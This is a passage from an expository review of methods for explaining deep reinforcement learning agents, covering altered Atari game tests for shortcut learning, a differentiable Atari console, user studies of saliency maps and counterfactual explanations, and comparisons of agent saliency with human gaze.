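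| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The last three columns help to interpret the second. In Pong, new agents learned the changed game easily and people did no worse, so the changed game's difficulty explains little of the original agents' collapse. In Boxing, people did worse too, so the agents' drop may only mean that fighting with one arm is harder.

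The result in Kangaroo has a different explanation. The player is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents earn most of their points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes those points, and even agents trained on the changed game scored nothing. The original agents' score of zero confirms that they hadn't learned to reach the joey, but it doesn't show that they relied on a misleading cue.

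### Why make the game easier?

An agent that fails on a harder game may have understood the original perfectly well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* therefore concentrates on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. The paper measures the change in performance after subtracting the score $R$ of random play in each version:

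$$\text{PC}=\frac{(M_{\text{changed}}-R_{\text{changed}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agents' margin over random play falls from 36 points to 7.4, a drop of 79%. The human players' margin rises from 6.3 points to 7.8, an increase of 24%.

The researchers checked their idea of "easier" with about 130 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation. Human performance rose in 13 of 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell noticeably in Ms. Pacman. The smaller study in the table had found an increase in Ms. Pacman, but some of its averages come from only three people. In contrast, IMPALA, the best of the ordinary agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

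The paper concludes that agents consistently learn shortcuts. This is probably true of many of them, but a drop in score doesn't identify the shortcut. The agent might rely on one cue that the change removed, or it might play badly on almost any frame that differs from its training. A control like the one in Breakout, with an equally large but irrelevant change, would help distinguish these two explanations. The paper also acknowledges that its variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to say whether a 50% drop in one game is worse than a 30% drop in another.

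Retraining an agent without the suspected cue provides further evidence. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the researchers prevented an object-based Pong agent from using the opponent's position in its distance calculations. The retrained agent did not have the problem.

### A console with known workings

Even a well-designed test can only rule out explanations somebody has thought of, because nobody knows the full mechanism inside a trained agent. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose studying a system whose mechanism is known. They rebuilt the Atari console as software in two programming languages. Both versions matched a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on 64 games.

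Unlike an ordinary emulator, the rebuilt console is differentiable, so gradients can pass from a pixel back to a byte of memory or a joystick input. Many steps in computer logic, such as choosing one instruction out of 256, have no useful gradient. At those steps the console computes the exact result in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smoothed version in the backward pass.

In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position is a whole number that selects a column of the screen. The ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is therefore zero everywhere, so a gradient map would wrongly show the joystick having no effect. After Maier and colleagues smoothed the choice of column, all of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. When they worked backwards from a movement to the right, they got +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left,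 and zero for up and down.

This checks an explanation of the console, not of a trained agent. Maier and colleagues say they haven't studied a learned agent or ranked any attribution methods. A correct account of how the joystick moves the cannon doesn't explain why an agent pushes the joystick. Maier and colleagues were also able to repair the gradient because they knew where it was getting lost, which nobody knows for a trained network.

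The console might still help explain agents if somebody connected one to it. A gradient traced back past the pixels into the game's memory could estimate how moving the ball slightly would affect the agent. That would be more useful than estimating the effect of brightening one pixel, although there would still be no known answer to check the estimate against.

### From a map to a verdict

Suppose a Pong agent's blur map is bright on the ball and both paddles, and somebody concludes that the agent tracks the ball. A test could go as follows:

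1. Write down the claim and a rival that would produce the same map. The claim is that the ball is salient, so the agent has learned where it will arrive, resulting in moving the paddle there. The rival is that the agent has learned to follow the opponent's paddle.
2. Find a change on which they disagree. If the opponent stops moving after its shot, an agent that tracks the ball should return as many shots as before, and one that follows the opponent should miss many of them.
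3. Make the change in the game's memory and check that it lasts. Let the game run until every image in the agent's stack comes from the changed version.
4. Choose a control that neither explanation says should matter, such as recolouring the score digits.
5. Confirm that the changed game is playable, by testing people or training a new agent on it.
6. Decide what would count against the claim before running anything. One rule would be to reject it if the agent returns less than three quarters of its usual share of shots while the control leaves that share almost unchanged.
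7. Test several separately trained agents over at least 30 games each, and record the share of shots returned as well as the score.

The published results cover part of this. In Pong, the scores of the PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent stopped moving, while new agents and people could play the changed game. These results don't include a control like the one in step 4, but the drop is large, and hiding the opponent also made an agent fail, so the claim that these agents simply track the ball is very probably false.

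The rival explanation isn't fully established either. Random play scores −20.1 on the changed game, so the agents were still returning some shots. They may use the ball a little, or the stationary opponent may still give a rough idea of where the ball started.

To test whether the agent relies on the ball or the opponent, one could save a few hundred moments when the ball is approaching and restore each three times, once unchanged, once with the opponent moved 20 pixels, and once with the ball's path moved 20 pixels. Some combinations will be unfamiliar to the agent, because the ball and the opponent nearly always line up in normal play. If the agent's paddle ends up 14 pixels from its position in the unchanged run when the opponent is moved, and 5 pixels from it when the ball's path is moved, the agent uses both but relies mostly on the opponent.

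## Whether the pictures help people judge an agent

The tests so far compared explanations with the agent, while studies with human participants measure whether seeing an explanation helps people judge the agent better. A map's accuracy doesn't determine whether it helps, because people may be unable to read an accurate map, or an inaccurate one may happen to point them towards the right answer. Saulières lists 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents, but studies of what people learn from them are much rarer. Participants in these studies did different tasks, such as picking out a bad agent, describing an agent's strategy or predicting its next action, and in some studies they also reported how satisfied they felt.

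### Spotting a bad agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents that played almost identically. One agent read its moves from hint pixels, while the other, a control, had learned from the game itself. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with blur maps added and judged again.

| Answer | Video only | Video with blur maps |
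|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. But there was no separate control group, so some students may have changed their answers because they had a second look, or because they assumed the new pictures were meant to correct them. The totals also don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the right answer and none switched away from it, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.016 on a two-sided sign test). If ten switched to the right answer and three switched away, the evidence would be weaker (p = 0.09).

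When shown the maps, 21 students said that the hint-reading agent mainly used the hint pixels. At least three of them must have recognised this but still not chosen the other agent as more robust. Seeing what an agent relies on therefore doesn't always lead people to the right judgement, even when the flaw is this simple.

Olson and colleagues ran a stronger test with 60 people who weren't machine-learning experts. The participants watched two Space Invaders agents, one normal and one that couldn't see its own ship, and said which was faulty and what it couldn't see. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, and answered again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactual states, while the rest saw the nearest recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently.

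| | Generated states, before | Generated states, after | Recorded frames, before | Recorded frames, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also identified the fault | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

Both groups had a second chance to answer, so the second chance alone can't explain why one improved so much. In one passage, Olson and colleagues say that the recorded frames also improved identification significantly, but their table and discussion show a fall from 19 correct answers to 14, which isn't statistically significant. The 17% who found the specific fault is close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

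The comparison wasn't perfectly even. For the generated states, the researchers chose the alternative action that most changed the agent's compressed hidden activations, but for the recorded frames they chose the nearest match. Participants also saw a chart of their earlier answers about what each agent paid attention to, and several said it heavily influenced them.

The generated states may have helped even though most of them were wrong. When Huber and colleagues re-ran the method on the same two agents, only 17% to 18% of the generated frames made the agent choose the named action. If the frames in the user study were similar, most of them didn't show what would change the agent's action. They could still reveal the fault, because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's frames. So the frames were useful for finding something the agent ignored, but that doesn't mean people can trust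 them to explain individual actions.

Olson and colleagues tried hiding other parts of the screen, but some of the resulting agents behaved too oddly on video, and an agent that couldn't see the enemies never learned to play well. The study therefore shows that counterfactual states can reveal one subtle kind of blindness, but not how well they reveal other faults, such as relying on a misleading cue.

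### Understanding an agent's strategy

Recognising a faulty agent is easier than working out what a competent one is trying to do. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this with 133 people and three Pac-Man agents. One agent had the normal reward, one earned reward only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

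Participants watched short video summaries of the agents. Some summaries used random moments, while others used varied moments at which the agent's Q-values differed greatly between actions. Half the participants also saw saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. All participants picked the objects most important to each agent's strategy, then chose which agent in each pair they would want to play for them.

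| | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Selected moments | Selected moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after picking objects, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Choosing better moments helped people much more than adding maps did. Maps made almost no difference to the object score when the moments were well chosen, and may have lowered it when the moments were random. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.07 on a two-sided test. With random moments, maps raised the share of correct choices between agents from 54% to 65%, but this wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.062).

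Most participants didn't mention the maps when explaining their answers. Widely spread saliency meant that the agent hadn't learned what mattered, but some people in the pilot studies took it as a sign that the agent was considering more information. The 19 participants with AI training seemed to benefit more when choosing between agents, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

The scoring may also have hidden some of the maps' value. Which objects counted as correct depended mainly on each agent's reward, but an agent rewarded for eating power pills doesn't necessarily rely on seeing them at every moment. An accurate map could therefore lead someone away from the answer marked as correct. When participants described the strategies in their own words, the average score with selected moments rose from 1.50 without maps to 2.13 with them (p = 0.088). The improvement came mainly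 from people noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

Huber and colleagues used a similar task to test GANterfactual-RL, their method for generating counterfactual states. They showed 81 people five moments from each of three Pac-Man agents and asked which objects were most important. People who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 out of three points, those who saw counterfactuals from the older method of Olson and colleagues averaged 1.18, and those who saw counterfactuals from the new method averaged 1.65. The new method's advantage was significant over both no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038).

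This is the best evidence that counterfactual states help people understand an agent's strategy, but excluding some participants weakens it. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and removed anyone who looked at no counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. They kept all 30 people in the group without counterfactuals, but only 23 in the group with the new method. If the excluded people were less attentive, removing them would have raised that group's average. Analysing everyone assigned to each group would avoid this problem.

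Better understanding didn't help people choose an agent for a particular goal, such as surviving longer or scoring more points. The researchers point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. In Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can eat blue ghosts and outscore an agent that survives longer, but many people assume that longer survival means a higher score.

Huber and colleagues also compare their participants' score, about half the maximum, with the 37% that people achieved with saliency maps in the 2021 study. But the tasks weren't equally difficult. People without local explanations did almost as well as those with maps in the 2021 study, but got only 27% of the available points in the later one. Nobody in either study saw both kinds of explanation for the same agent, so the results don't directly show that counterfactual states are better than saliency maps.

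### Predicting the next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each of the 124 participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The reward bars split each Q-value into parts, such as the expected reward from damaging enemies and the expected penalty for damaging allies.

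Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so explanations could help only with later decisions. No group improved over time. When the agent made counterintuitive choices, all four groups did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three other decision points, people shown both types of explanation did worst and people shown neither did best. Some people shown both types tried to account for everything they had seen, when a simple guess about the weakest enemy would have been right.

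The explanations helped more when people described the agent's overall approach at the end. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Everyone who saw reward bars, taken together, also scored clearly higher than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), but the evidence for a benefit from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The eight people who noticed that the agent irrationally expected penalties for harming its allies had all seen reward bars. Saliency maps seemed better at showing how the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die.

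The researchers made the maps by changing meaningful properties, such as an object's health or whether it was friendly, instead of blurring parts of the frame, and the game wasn't an Atari game. Still, the results suggest that people can understand an agent better in general without getting better at predicting what it will do. According to Huber and colleagues, Iyer and colleagues also found that saliency maps gave no clear advantage in predicting actions.

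Reward bars show which rewards the agent expects, which saliency maps leave out. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested reward bars with video summaries because saliency maps had done poorly in the 2021 study. Reward bars require an agent that learns each kind of reward separately, so an investigator can't simply add them to an Atari agent that has already been trained.

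### Chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by giving 40 chess players 15 puzzles. The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with one of three maps showing which pieces mattered to Stockfish's move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Score of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
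| Score of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped players, while the two older scores seem to have made them worse. However, the paper's text contradicts the table by describing the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps". The table also doesn't match the introduction's claims that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts the time by 31% over existing approaches. The size of these differences, especially in the last row, is uncertain until someone checks the original answers.

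The study also tested whether players could find a strong move using each map as a hint, not whether they could judge the agent. Players might do just as well if a chess coach who knew nothing about Stockfish highlighted the important pieces. The result supports using SARFA as a teaching aid, but it doesn't show that SARFA identifies what drives Stockfish's choice or helps anyone notice when Stockfish is wrong.

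### Feeling better informed

All 60 participants in the faulty-agent study by Olson and colleagues said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw recorded frames, whose correct answers fell from 19 to 14. Asking people whether an explanation helped them would not have revealed the main difference between the two methods.

Pictures can also improve people's understanding of an agent without making them more satisfied. In the GANterfactual-RL study, people who saw the older method's counterfactuals identified more important objects than those who saw none, but were less satisfied, averaging 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77. The new method's counterfactuals helped people understand the agents much better, but didn't improve satisfaction over having none. Some participants complained about visual artefacts, and interpreting an extra picture takes effort.

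More realistic pictures aren't necessarily more useful. Olson and colleagues asked another 30 people to rate Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, their generated states 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. Yet in the faulty-agent study, the generated states helped people and the recorded frames didn't. The recorded frames often differed from the original in many ways, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered.

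### Comparing maps with human gaze

Another approach is to compare an agent's saliency map with where people look while playing, as *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does for PPO agents in six Atari games. The gaze recordings came from experts who played almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look at what mattered. The researchers trained a network to predict human gaze for frames that only the agents had reached. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on held-out data.

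Across 100 frames per game, the average correlation between the agents' blur maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. Maps from agents trained from different random starting points had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another. Training therefore made the agents somewhat more similar to people, but they were still far more similar to one another.

A correlation penalises an agent for relying on things people don't look at. Guo and colleagues wanted a second measure that mainly penalises missing what people do look at, so they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

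$$\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i},$$

where $Q$ is the human map and $P$ the agent's map, each summing to one. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose people put 80% of their gaze on the ball and 20% on the paddle. An agent with 40% of its saliency on the ball, 10% on the paddle and 50% on the score has a divergence of 0.69. If it has only 1% on the ball, 49% on the paddle and 50% on the score, the divergence rises to 3.33. Extra saliency on the score still has some cost, because it leaves less for everything else.

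Better agents tend to have maps that look more like human gaze. During training, this similarity rose with the agent's score, with an average correlation of 0.81, but many things change steadily during training and would correlate with the score too. Guo and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing already trained agents from six other algorithms. They found an average correlation of 0.63 over five games, though six algorithms is a small sample.

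That is evidence about how similar agents are to people, but not about whether the maps are accurate. People watch the ball in Pong, so an accurate map of one of the agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead should look unlike human gaze. A program that always highlighted the ball would match human gaze better but give a false account of the agent. The correlation of 0.17 for untrained networks shows that some similarity can arise before an agent has learned anything, because visible objects attract both saliency and human gaze.

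Gaze isn't a complete record of what people use. A player can remember the oxygen level in Seaquest without looking at the meter again, or notice a ghost in peripheral vision. Guo and colleagues show a Seaquest frame in which an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 had saliency on the oxygen meter, while the predicted human gaze was on an approaching enemy. This difference doesn't mean the agent was wrong to rely on oxygen, but agents with a discount factor of 0.9 focused more on the enemy and scored 15% higher, so here the comparison did suggest a useful change to training.

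Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to diagnose failures. Just before agents lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge, their maps were less like human gaze than usual, which the researchers interpreted as failing to notice important objects. In Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, the maps became more like human gaze, which they interpreted as noticing the right things but choosing the wrong action. A simpler explanation for Ms. Pacman may be that a ghost about to catch Pac-Man is right next to him, so the human and agent maps both concentrate on that small area. Comparing these frames with equally close encounters that the agent survived would help to separate the two explanations.

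Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps from their built-in attention layers with human gaze. The maps show weights that the network uses in its own computation, so they are correct whether or not people look at the same places.

### A test that separates convincing pictures from true ones

A better study would use agents whose habits are already known from experiments on the game. For example, researchers could train several Pong agents that track the ball and several that follow the opponent, then confirm the difference by freezing the opponent after its shot. The two kinds should play equally well in the normal game, so that people can't tell them apart by the score or an ordinary video.

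Each participant would watch agents one at a time, half of each kind, predict whether each agent will keep returning the ball when the opponent freezes, and rate their confidence in the prediction. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four versions of the same videos. The percentages below are invented and show two possible outcomes.

| What participants see | Correct if people learn from the maps | Correct if the maps only persuade |
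|---|---|---|
| No map | 50% | 50% |
| The agent's own map | 80% | 50% |
| A map from the other kind of agent, made on the same frames | 20% | 50% |
| Outlines of moving objects, made without using an agent | 50% | 50% |

The swapped maps are the most informative addition. If the maps distinguish the agents and people can read them, swapping them should lead people to the wrong answer. If people do equally well with real and swapped maps, they aren't learning anything specific to the agent, even if both versions make them more confident. This is a real possibility, since the published map of a Pong agent that followed its opponent highlighted the ball and both paddles. The outlines show how much a sensible-looking picture raises confidence by itself.

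Showing agents one at a time also lets researchers measure whether an explanation makes people suspicious of good agents. Greydanus et al. and Olson et al. couldn't measure this because their participants always compared a good agent with a bad one.

The researchers should select the moments by a fixed rule and show the same ones to every group, because the choice of moments had a large effect in the 2021 study. They should also give everyone the same attention checks, including people who see no map. If each person judges one agent, detecting a rise from 50% to 75% correct with 80% power requires about 58 people per group, roughly twice as many as in most of the groups above.
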